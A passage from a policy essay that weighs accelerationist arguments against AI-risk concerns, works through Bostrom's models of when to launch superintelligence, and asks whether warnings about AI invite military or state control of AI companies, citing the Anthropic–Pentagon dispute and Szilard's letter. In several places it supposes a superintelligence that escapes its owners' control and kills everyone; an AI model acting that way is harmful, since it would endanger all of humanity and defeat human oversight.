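The factual steps are weak too. England's equation compares how likely a system is to end up in one state or another. That depends on several things besides how much energy each state dissipates, including how close each is to thermal equilibrium and how easily the system could return to its earlier state. In the critique's example, sunlight eventually becomes heat whether it lands on a tree's leaves or on bare soil, so dissipation gives no reason to expect the tree. Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy in total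 as Earth does and has no life. The equation also applies only to systems driven from outside, and as far as anyone knows, there is nothing outside the universe.

The founders have a much better argument about markets. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. By analogy, many firms trying different things should find good uses for a technology sooner than a planner would. Regulators work with crude models of the economy, information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and a mistake at the top affects everyone below. These are good reasons to leave most technologies to experiment and competition.

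But selection works by letting some members of a population fail while others survive, so it can't correct an error that kills the whole population. The argument therefore assumes that no single AI failure could be that large, which AI-risk advocates dispute.

### Baptists, bootleggers and toasters

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, published an essay in June 2023 called *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he described developing AI as "a moral obligation" that we have to ourselves and our children. He expects AI to improve almost everything that intelligence improves, including medicine, and he thinks fear is the main obstacle.

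Marc Andreessen and the e/acc founders want much the same policy but disagree about what AI is. The founders expect intelligence to leave biology behind and spread to the stars in machines. Andreessen thinks AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and he calls the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". His reassurance therefore depends on the founders being wrong about what AI will become. He nevertheless listed one of them, Beff Jezos, among the "patron saints" at the end of a later manifesto.

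Andreessen's toaster comparison is a poor answer to AI-risk advocates. A chess program isn't alive either, and has no feelings about winning, but it still finds moves that beat you. The advocates worry about that kind of competence in pursuit of the wrong goal. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what evidence would show that the fear is mistaken, because anyone who can't answer can find grounds for alarm in whatever happens.

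Much of the a16z essay is about why people fear AI. Andreessen says that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, has set off a moral panic, in which people convince one another that it will destroy society. He concedes that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. A long record of false alarms is a reason to be sceptical of a new alarm, but people still have to examine how it differs from the earlier ones.

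Andreessen's other explanation is that alarm serves certain interests. He draws on a story economists tell about Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling it illegally. He compares sincere AI-risk advocates to the Baptists, and companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors to the bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers promoted as a fix for banks that were "too big to fail". He says it left those banks much larger.

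This is a useful warning about how rules get written, and a good reason to prefer rules that a small company can follow. It doesn't tell us whether AI is dangerous, since Andreessen says that even Baptists who are right become cover for the bootleggers. He also says that salaried safety researchers are bootleggers because they earn a living from fear. By that test, investors in AI companies are bootleggers too, because they earn money from the absence of rules.

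Andreessen turned the complaint into an accusation that October, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him saying that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what humans and machines could achieve together. In the manifesto's most notorious passage, reproduced by Fortune (2023), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". He doesn't seem to have changed his mind. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

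"Murder" is the wrong word, because murderers mean to kill. If failing to bring about a life-saving technology were murder, an investor who backed a cryptocurrency instead of a vaccine would be a murderer. But a regulator who needlessly delayed a working drug for a year would be doing something terrible, whatever we called it. Apart from the accusation of murder, Andreessen's sentence is a claim about how many deaths delaying AI would cause.

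### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would end all those deaths the moment it arrived, but might instead kill everyone. If it arrived a year later, 60 million people would die in the meantime. Among people alive today, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million.

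The sum assumes that only people now alive matter, that every death counts equally, and that nothing else changes during the year. Other assumptions give other answers:

| What changes | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the basic sum) | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | about 0.4 points |
| AI gives each person who would have died only ten more years | under 0.2 points |
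| The catastrophe kills half of humanity, not all of it | 1.5 points |
| The delay lasts ten years | about 7.5 points |

The third row counts years of life instead of deaths. If 60 million people each miss ten extra years, a year's delay means 600 million lost years of life. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years. If AI would let people live for centuries, counting years instead of deaths makes little difference, because everyone who misses out loses roughly the same amount.

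The cut in risk needed to justify a delay is also smaller when the risk is high, because an AI that kills everyone wouldn't have saved the 60 million. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, a year's delay needs to lower it by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Slow medical trials don't by themselves reduce the number of lives lost by delaying AI, even though AI couldn't save anyone until the trials were over. If the trials can't begin until the AI exists, a year's delay pushes the whole timetable back by a year, and some 60 million people still miss the cure, though slow trials mean that these deaths come later. The number falls only if hospitals and regulators use the extra year to prepare.

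The case for delay depends mostly on how much a year of safety work can reduce the risk from AI. Many of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey put that risk at 10% or more. If it is 10%, a year of safety work has to remove about 7% of the danger to outweigh the deaths caused by waiting, which doesn't sound impossible. If the risk is 1%, the same year has to remove three-quarters of it, which sounds impossible. If the risk is below 0.75%, no amount of safety work can make up for the delay. Andreessen thinks the risk of AI deciding to kill us is practically zero, so he opposes delay. People who think the risk is higher can accept his count of the deaths from delay and still want to wait.

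### Counting people who don't exist yet

All these sums leave out people who haven't been born. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, included them. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that each could support about 10 billion people. On those figures, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the region. If digital people count as well, the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

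Nobody in e/acc has produced a larger number than that, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion from it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose very little of the available time, while extinction would lose all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. Adding one percentage point to the risk of losing the whole future loses the same amount on average. Bostrom therefore held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By existential risk he means the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

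Delay is risky even on this view, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented could end civilisation in the meantime. If the chance of that were, for illustration, 0.1% a year, each year of delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Anyone who cares about the far future would therefore stop waiting once safety work became too slow to achieve that.

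Many people reject the premise that potential people count this way. They think it is bad to harm someone who exists or will exist, but that nobody is wronged by never being conceived. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. In a short final section of the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that people who hold them should put more weight on speed, since fast progress might let those alive now live long enough to enjoy the results. They would have to weigh the risk that people alive now die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the benefits arrive.

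### Superintelligence as surgery

Twenty-three years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighed the risks of developing superintelligence against the risks of delaying it, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing it to a heart patient having a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often use. The patient is still in danger if he refuses surgery, and so are we if we don't develop AI, because everyone now alive will die without some drastic advance in medicine.

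In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

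The 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

Bostrom's next model adds that option. People die at a steady yearly rate *m*₀ before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀, and safety work shrinks it at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that gives people the longest expected life is

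*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. These are some of the results that Bostrom gives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
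| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If it makes almost no progress, waiting does almost nothing to reduce the risk, and if it progresses very fast, it is soon finished and a long delay is unnecessary.

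Bostrom then varies the values behind the model. If people care less about years in the distant future, centuries of extra life are worth less to them, and they should wait longer. They should launch sooner if life afterward would be better, and later if they are averse to risk, though the added delay is smaller than one might expect. When all three are combined, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

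The model's steady death rate is a serious weakness. A rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average lifespan but puts the deaths in the wrong years. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so the model exaggerates how many lives would be lost in a short delay. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, launching immediately is best under Bostrom's formula whenever the risk is below about 19%. With the real death rate, that threshold drops to about 6%, and the best wait at a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

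The error matters less for longer delays, since today's young people will eventually be old. But accelerationists would most like to quote the results for short delays.

Bostrom's other main result, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", favors building the dangerous system quickly and pausing before launch. Safety researchers can learn more once the system exists, because they can test it directly and even use it to help them. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety work speeds up sharply for a few months, then slows down as researchers run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. The best pause, once the system exists, is about nine months. If the developers could have the system immediately, they should take it and pause for 16 months, which would still mean launching 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

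He also finds that a flexible policy, which allows a launch when safety tests go well and more work when they don't, does better than any fixed launch date. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The comparison with surgery fails on consent. A patient chooses for himself, but launching advanced AI would put 8 billion people at risk together, and their interests differ. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people have less to lose by waiting. He also considers people's concern for their families, but reckons that it roughly cancels out because we love our parents as well as our children. That leaves out many people's wish, unrelated to their own relatives, for humanity to continue after they die.

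Bostrom doesn't treat the results as policy advice. He leaves the question of future generations to separate work and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push AI development towards less scrupulous companies or into the military, or become a permanent ban.

### What can wait and what can't

AI-risk advocates often reply to accelerationists that humanity can still get the benefits of AI after a delay, but can't undo extinction. However, people who die during the delay, as a 75-year-old with heart failure might, will never get those benefits. The reply is still decisive if future people count for as much as they do in *Astronomical Waste*. If they don't, it works only if waiting reduces the risk enough to justify the deaths.

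It is more promising to ask which AI anyone wants to slow. Fortune's response to the manifesto questioned whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and added that AI could end lives as well as save them. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists and is far from a superintelligence. A limit on the most powerful general systems need not apply to programs like it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who calls himself a techno-optimist, made the broader point in another Fortune article (2023) that people can be optimistic about technology in the long term without ignoring its risks. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed speeding up protective technologies in particular.

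Bostrom's model unexpectedly supports this reply, because it implies that better medicine developed without superintelligence would let us wait longer for superintelligence. Suppose more limited AI or ordinary medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people now alive could then expect to live for many more decades. Bostrom calculates that 50 years of extra safety work would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today.

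He doubts that such medicine will arrive quickly, though, because clinical trials take time. It may also be hard to separate safe systems from dangerous ones if the general models that worry people most also do the most useful research. Slowing only superintelligence would delay fewer benefits than slowing all AI, but it would still postpone the largest one if only superintelligence can defeat ageing.

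Andreessen's history of false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks. People learned to make cars safer by studying crashes, but if a superintelligence got out of control, there might be nobody left to learn from it. His list leaves out cases where caution was right. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

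Still, the accelerationists are right that caution can kill. Burning coal causes far more deaths than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity, so more people died in countries that stuck with coal because the public feared reactors. Hardly anyone blamed those who had objected to the reactors. Regulators can expect a scandal if they approve a dangerous drug, but if they delay a good one, they usually hear nothing from the people it would have saved. AI regulators will have the same incentive to delay, and anyone arguing honestly for slowing down has to count the people who would die in the meantime.

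Andreessen is wrong that *any* deceleration costs lives. Even in Bostrom's model, which counts only people alive today and overstates how fast they die, people facing a 20% risk from AI live longer on average if they wait, provided safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. But the gain comes from the safety work. If developers do nothing to make AI safer during a year's delay, just as many people die waiting, and the survivors face the same risk afterwards.

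## Does alarm about AI invite the military to take it over?

According to Tegmark, Page feared that "AI paranoia" might lead the military to take over AI. Other writers have since described how this could happen. If people who warn about AI describe it as something like a weapon and officials believe them, the state might seize the technology, or leave it with its owners and dictate how they use it.

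Any of these steps could fail. The warnings might make the public think of lost jobs rather than weapons. Officials might ignore the warnings or respond with safety rules. Even if every step happens, AI-risk advocates are to blame only if the state would otherwise have stayed out, acted later or taken less control, and an army could want AI simply because it is useful, without anyone raising an alarm.

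### A private company with a bomb

The best-known recent version of the argument is *Anthropic and Alignment*, which the technology business writer Ben Thompson published on Stratechery in March 2026. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asked what would follow if Amodei meant the comparison literally.

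Thompson considers international law fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't safely bomb North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons that limit what even the strongest country can do. If AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, he argues, a company that builds it and keeps the final say over its use is creating a rival to the American military. He thinks no government would tolerate this, so either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. He grants that current models are obviously not that powerful yet, but says nobody has argued more loudly than Amodei that they will be.

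Thompson says he was describing what states do, not endorsing it. He said on the online talk show TBPN that the essay "was not a normative article", that he wished he had made this clear in it, and that he shared Anthropic's concern about surveillance. His defense is mostly fair. But he also wrote that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality" and that he didn't want a San Francisco executive making such decisions, so readers had some reason to think he was giving advice.

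Two weeks later Andreessen's firm, a16z, published a more vivid version. Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in 1945, facing an invasion of Japan that could cost enormous numbers of lives. The McBombalds Corporation, a private maker of fast food and weapons, calls to say it has tested an atomic bomb and has two more in stock. It will sell them only with a switch that disarms them near any population centre. The company will keep its own arsenal without the switch, and assures the president that its executives are trustworthy. Torenberg admits that the right response isn't obvious, but argues that anyone who objects to the government having such a weapon must explain why somebody else deserves it more.

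That is a reasonable demand, but the story depends on Amodei being right about AI. Andreessen himself has compared AI to a toaster. If he is right, McBombalds sells an ordinary product, and Truman has no reason to care what conditions it sets. Accelerationists can't consistently argue both that AI is an ordinary product the state should leave alone and that it is a superweapon no company should control. Torenberg avoids the contradiction by writing "if", so his argument works only against people who already think AI is extremely powerful.

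The economics blogger Noah Smith reaches Thompson's conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, arguing that a government without a monopoly on force can't make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. If one company had sole control of a superintelligence, Smith writes, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. He therefore expects any state to try to seize control of the most advanced AI as soon as it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

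These are strong arguments that states will want to control very powerful AI, but they give little support to Page's complaint about alarm. In both Thompson's and Smith's reasoning, the state acts because of what the technology can do, so it would act against a company whatever the company said about its models. Alarm could still matter by making officials notice sooner, but the more likely the state was to seize the technology anyway, the less the people who gave warning can be blamed for it.

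### Which warnings sound like an invitation?

David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the White House's AI czar, blamed AI companies' chief executives for hyping the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. He was responding on 5 June 2026 to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies, which he acknowledged appealed even to conservatives (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had begun to retract their predictions of mass unemployment, he wrote, but "the damage to public trust is done". He said he could "almost support" the proposal as a tax on their stupidity.

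Sacks nevertheless opposed nationalisation because he thought it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. A government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, put Americans under mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. In his view, America would not have won the race with China if it ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

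Sacks's fear of state surveillance resembles Page's, but the alarm he describes is mostly about jobs. People who expect to lose their income to AI might well want a share of its profits, and politicians were offering them one. On the same day, President Trump said he was discussing a partnership in which pieces of the companies "could be given to the American public", and predicted that this would make people like AI better. Paying the public a dividend doesn't give the military control of AI. Government shareholdings might later become a means of control, and Sanders did want the government to be able to block harmful decisions, but this route to military control is longer and less certain than the one Page had in mind.

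A company can also invite the government in directly, without any public alarm about AI. Ma cites a report by the news site NOTUS that Altman had pitched government shareholdings to Trump in early 2025. According to Futurism, Altman also said in March 2026 that it "might be better" if building human-level AI were a government project.

Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells data software to the military, thinks Silicon Valley will bring nationalisation on itself if it takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also refuses to help the armed forces. Musk called this a good point. In Karp's version, the refusal partly provokes the state, and a company could refuse military work without saying anything alarming about AI.

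Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, puts more weight on warnings about dangerous models. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that calls for nationalisation followed the release of ChatGPT and returned after Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too powerful for immediate public release. He considers "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes or profit-sharing) the same mistake, because both lead officials to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather address people's concerns through broad taxes or general regulations.

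The events happened in the order Thierer gives, but that doesn't show that the warnings caused the calls. ChatGPT was a popular product, and its release first made many people think about powerful AI. With Mythos, the warning and the capability arrived together, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

Thompson relies heavily on Amodei's comparison with North Korea, which Amodei made to argue that the United States shouldn't sell chips to a rival. That argument rests on the claim that AI will give great power to whoever controls it. AI-risk advocates add that perhaps nobody will be able to control it. A general who believes only the first claim will want the technology as soon as possible, while one who believes both has a reason to be careful with it.

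Advocates usually have to claim both that AI is powerful and that nobody can control it, since an uncontrollable system is frightening only if it is powerful. But their listeners can accept only the claim they like. I think the most plausible form of Page's worry is that officials may learn from the warnings that AI is powerful and forget the claim about control.

### Do officials believe the warnings?

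For most of Trump's second term, officials didn't share the alarm about AI. Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collects their remarks in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that made AI companies test their models for safety and share the results with the government.

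By May 2026 the same administration was discussing a formal review of new models before their release. It also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. Newton attributes the change to the model itself, which was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a risk to national security. Officials could judge this independently of Anthropic, because the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

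One demonstration thus persuaded these officials after years of public warnings had failed. It isn't a clean test, because Anthropic's own warning may have made them look at Mythos sooner or more closely. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise predicts that state control will depend on both leaps in capability and how governments perceive the risk, and experts can influence that perception.

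The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic fits the theory less well. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude in January 2026, before Mythos, when the administration was still dismissing talk of danger. Pentagon officials already had Claude on their classified systems and wanted to use it without conditions. They could want that without believing AI-risk advocates' warnings.

### Szilard's letter

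The atomic bomb offers a historical test, because the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the weapon, feared it, and eventually took his fears to a government. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and tried to keep it secret for the next six years. When he offered his patent to the British War Office, which ran the army, it wasn't interested in the possible superweapon and saw no reason to classify the patent. Nobody had yet found an element in which the reaction would work. Szilard therefore assigned the patent to the Admiralty in 1936, which agreed to keep it secret.

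In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that led to the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Armies then took notice without Szilard's help. That April the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant told the German war ministry that the new physics might make possible an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and by the autumn the German army had a research programme.

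Szilard drafted his letter to President Roosevelt that summer, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August. They warned that Germany might build atomic bombs and suggested that the United States begin its own work. Roosevelt set up a committee, which made slow progress. A calculation made in Britain in March 1940 had more effect. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a bomb might need only one to ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, so an aircraft could carry it. The British began a project and pressed the Americans to take the matter seriously. Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme in October 1941, more than two years after the letter.

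Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, plays down Einstein's importance in *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?*. He also warns in the original version, *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), that nobody can know what would have followed if one fact about the past had been different.

But scientists did more than write the letter. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues that the United States would not have made such an effort if so many scientists hadn't pushed for it and volunteered to take part. In its peak year the bomb project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

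The two accounts are compatible. Armies would have taken an interest in fission whatever Szilard did, as Germany's did, but scientists strongly influenced how soon anyone built a bomb. So Page's side can fairly claim that experts' warnings can speed up a military project, even if they don't create the military's interest in it.

The content of the warning matters, though. Szilard told Roosevelt that an enemy might get the bomb first, and asked him to start building. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. According to Time, Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger". Belfield finds the same pattern in the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 they found that it had four, while the United States had about forty. He wrote the essay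 to warn AI-risk advocates that they might make Szilard's mistake, by convincing themselves that a rival was about to build dangerous AI and calling for a crash programme to beat it.

A warning that a technology might destroy its owner can make a military less interested in it. One of the reasons Belfield gives for Germany's decision not to pursue an atomic bomb is that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. This was probably a minor reason, since German officials also expected the bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans considered the same danger, calculated that it was remote, and went ahead. Still, Heisenberg's doubts are unlikely to have made the bomb more attractive to the German army.

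The events of 1945 are the best support for Page's fear. In July some 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and that Truman make the decision himself. By then the weapon belonged to the government, and the people who had asked for it had very little influence over its use.

### Would a worried state seize the companies?

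Even if a government accepts that AI is dangerous, the Manhattan Project is a poor model for its response, for reasons that Thompson himself gave on TBPN. The American government started and funded the bomb project, whereas AI companies started as private businesses. The industry's spending on data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, while the companies' government contracts are worth billions at most, so they can afford to build the models only by selling them to everyone. Thompson compares this to the early days of the chipmaker Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce was willing to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because he expected the ordinary market to be far larger.

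A state that seized an AI company might also fail to get what it wanted. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points out that a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading company and a mediocre one. If they resigned after the seizure, the government would be left with buildings and a model that would soon be out of date.

These obstacles make outright ownership less likely, but they don't remove the danger Page described. A military can leave a company privately owned and still control how people use its AI, through contracts, legal orders and threats. This would be cheaper than buying the company, and the researchers might stay.

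A worried state could also choose rules that keep both companies and the military in check. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who has long called for more government oversight of AI, responds in a broadcast about the Pentagon dispute to Andreessen's complaint that everyone who used to want government control of AI now opposes it (Wiblin, 2026). He compares AI policy to a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety. Someone who supported the law could consistently object if the chief closed streets at random and demanded bribes to reopen them. Similarly, people can want the government to test dangerous models without wanting it to force a company to help with mass surveillance.

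The response to Mythos supports this distinction. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a civilian body in the Commerce Department early access to their models, according to Platformer. Newton warns that an administration could abuse such reviews, for instance by blocking models whose opinions it dislikes or demanding favours. But testing by a civilian agency is very different from military command, and it is roughly what many AI-risk advocates had been asking for.

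Public alarm doesn't necessarily help the military either. Wiblin cites a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to limit what the military does with their products as wanted the military to use them without limits. This suggests that people who are nervous about AI can also be nervous about armies having it, though the poll doesn't show how people would answer after an attack or during a war.

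### Is a threat a justification?

Wiblin accepts much of Thompson's prediction, but accuses him of treating a prediction of what powerful people will do as a reason for everyone else to accept it. For example, a shopkeeper who refuses to pay gangsters for protection may be foolish, and they may well burn down the shop, but they still have no right to the money. Thompson told TBPN that people ultimately pay taxes because somebody with a gun will come if they don't. But taxes differ from protection money, mainly because a tax collector has to follow a law that sets how much each person owes, and a taxpayer can challenge the bill in court.

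Thompson could agree with all this, since he says he wasn't justifying the Pentagon, and his prediction would still be useful to a company deciding whether to fight the government. Wiblin replies that Anthropic's resistance might not be naive, because a company that wins in court makes it harder for the government to coerce the next one.

Wiblin also doubts that Thompson's theory explains what the Pentagon did. A government that really thought companies were building private nuclear weapons would worry about all of them, including those that had accepted looser contracts. It would try to stop incompetent people from building such systems and keep the designs from leaking to China. It would also ask Congress for new powers and avoid antagonising the researchers it needed. In March 2026 Wiblin saw the government doing none of these things, only punishing one company over a contract.

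That argument was good when he made it, but it is a little weaker now because the government began to consider rules for the whole industry after Mythos. The theory seems to explain what states do once they have seen a dangerous capability better than it explains why this government turned on Anthropic.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written while the Pentagon had yet to act on its threats, Scott Alexander argues that it had no need to threaten the company with ruin. The Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions in the original contract, and if it no longer liked them, it could cancel the contract and buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI. He concedes that AI's strategic importance might have made the dispute a matter of national security if there had been no other suppliers.

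This is a good answer to Torenberg as long as several companies sell comparable models, but Truman has only one company to call. If a single AI company got far ahead of the others, or if all of them refused the same request, Alexander's easy alternative would disappear. For that case, he discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and considers it less bad than the supply-chain designation. The government would have to use compulsion openly and suffer the bad publicity, which Alexander thinks is how the system is supposed to work.

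Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, defends the Pentagon on democratic grounds. Even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and he thinks elected leaders should decide, not executives. Thompson quotes him with approval in Stratechery, though he says his own argument doesn't depend on Luckey's. Luckey is right that letting suppliers write military policy is a problem, and Wiblin agrees that it could be a reason to end the contract. But a democracy also lets people decline to work on things they think are wrong, and the government's right to choose its weapons doesn't entitle it to destroy a company that won't make them.

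Thompson and his critics disagree less about the remedy than their tone suggests. Both Thompson and Alexander would prefer the state to act through rules that bind it as well as the companies. Thompson wants Congress to pass a law against AI surveillance, so that neither an executive nor a general decides how far the surveillance may go. Alexander would more readily accept the government compelling a company under an existing law than making an improvised threat.

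### Would it help to keep quiet?

Even if warnings about AI do attract the military, AI-risk advocates might not avoid its attention by saying less. During the Second World War, American physicists stopped publishing their work on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from Western journals, guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

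Hiding what AI can do would be even harder. Companies have to advertise their models to customers and investors, and a military can buy access and test them. Smith expects governments to fully grasp the danger of AI agents only after someone uses one in an attack, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. If he is right, silence would only delay the state's interest until a disaster, when officials would be frightened, rushed and probably willing to take much more control than they would have earlier.

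Warnings can also make a military more careful. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons partly because it thought its models weren't reliable enough and would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. Thompson thought this was a weak reason for a supplier to impose a limit, because judging weapons is the military's job. But officers can't judge a weapon well if its builders don't tell them about its faults.

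Advocates could still choose their comparisons more carefully. When they liken AI to nuclear weapons, officials hear that it is powerful and that rivals must not have it, but little about the possibility that its owners will lose control of it. Advocates who want to discourage a military takeover should talk more about that possibility. Companies will keep announcing what their models can do, so if everyone else stopped talking about the danger, officials would hear only about the capabilities that make them want the technology.

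## How far have governments and militaries taken control of AI?

A military can get AI by buying it, by commanding the company that makes it, or by owning that company. A buyer gets whatever the seller agrees to sell. Command means forcing a company to supply something, or punishing it until it gives in. An owner can replace the managers and decide what the company builds. Page's prediction was about command and ownership, since an army that buys software on agreed terms hasn't taken anything over.

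By December 2026 the American military was buying a lot of AI and had tried hard to command one company, while politicians had talked about ownership. The simplest explanation for most of this is that the military found AI useful and didn't want suppliers to dictate how it was used. Page would presumably have blamed alarm about AI instead.

### Google walks out and comes back

Page was running Alphabet, Google's parent company, when Google took on its first notorious military AI project. The Pentagon had set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage.

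Google's own staff objected afterwards: more than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Fei-Fei Li, then the chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, had expected trouble and urged colleagues by email not to mention AI when they announced the contract. In June Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew it. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but said it would still help the armed forces with work such as cybersecurity and training.

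Alarm about AI thus had roughly the opposite of the effect Page predicted, because it prompted Google, a leading company, to leave a military project. Palantir and other contractors continued the AI work, and Maven grew into a system that the American military uses to find targets. But the Pentagon acted as a customer, and made no attempt to keep Google or to punish it for leaving.

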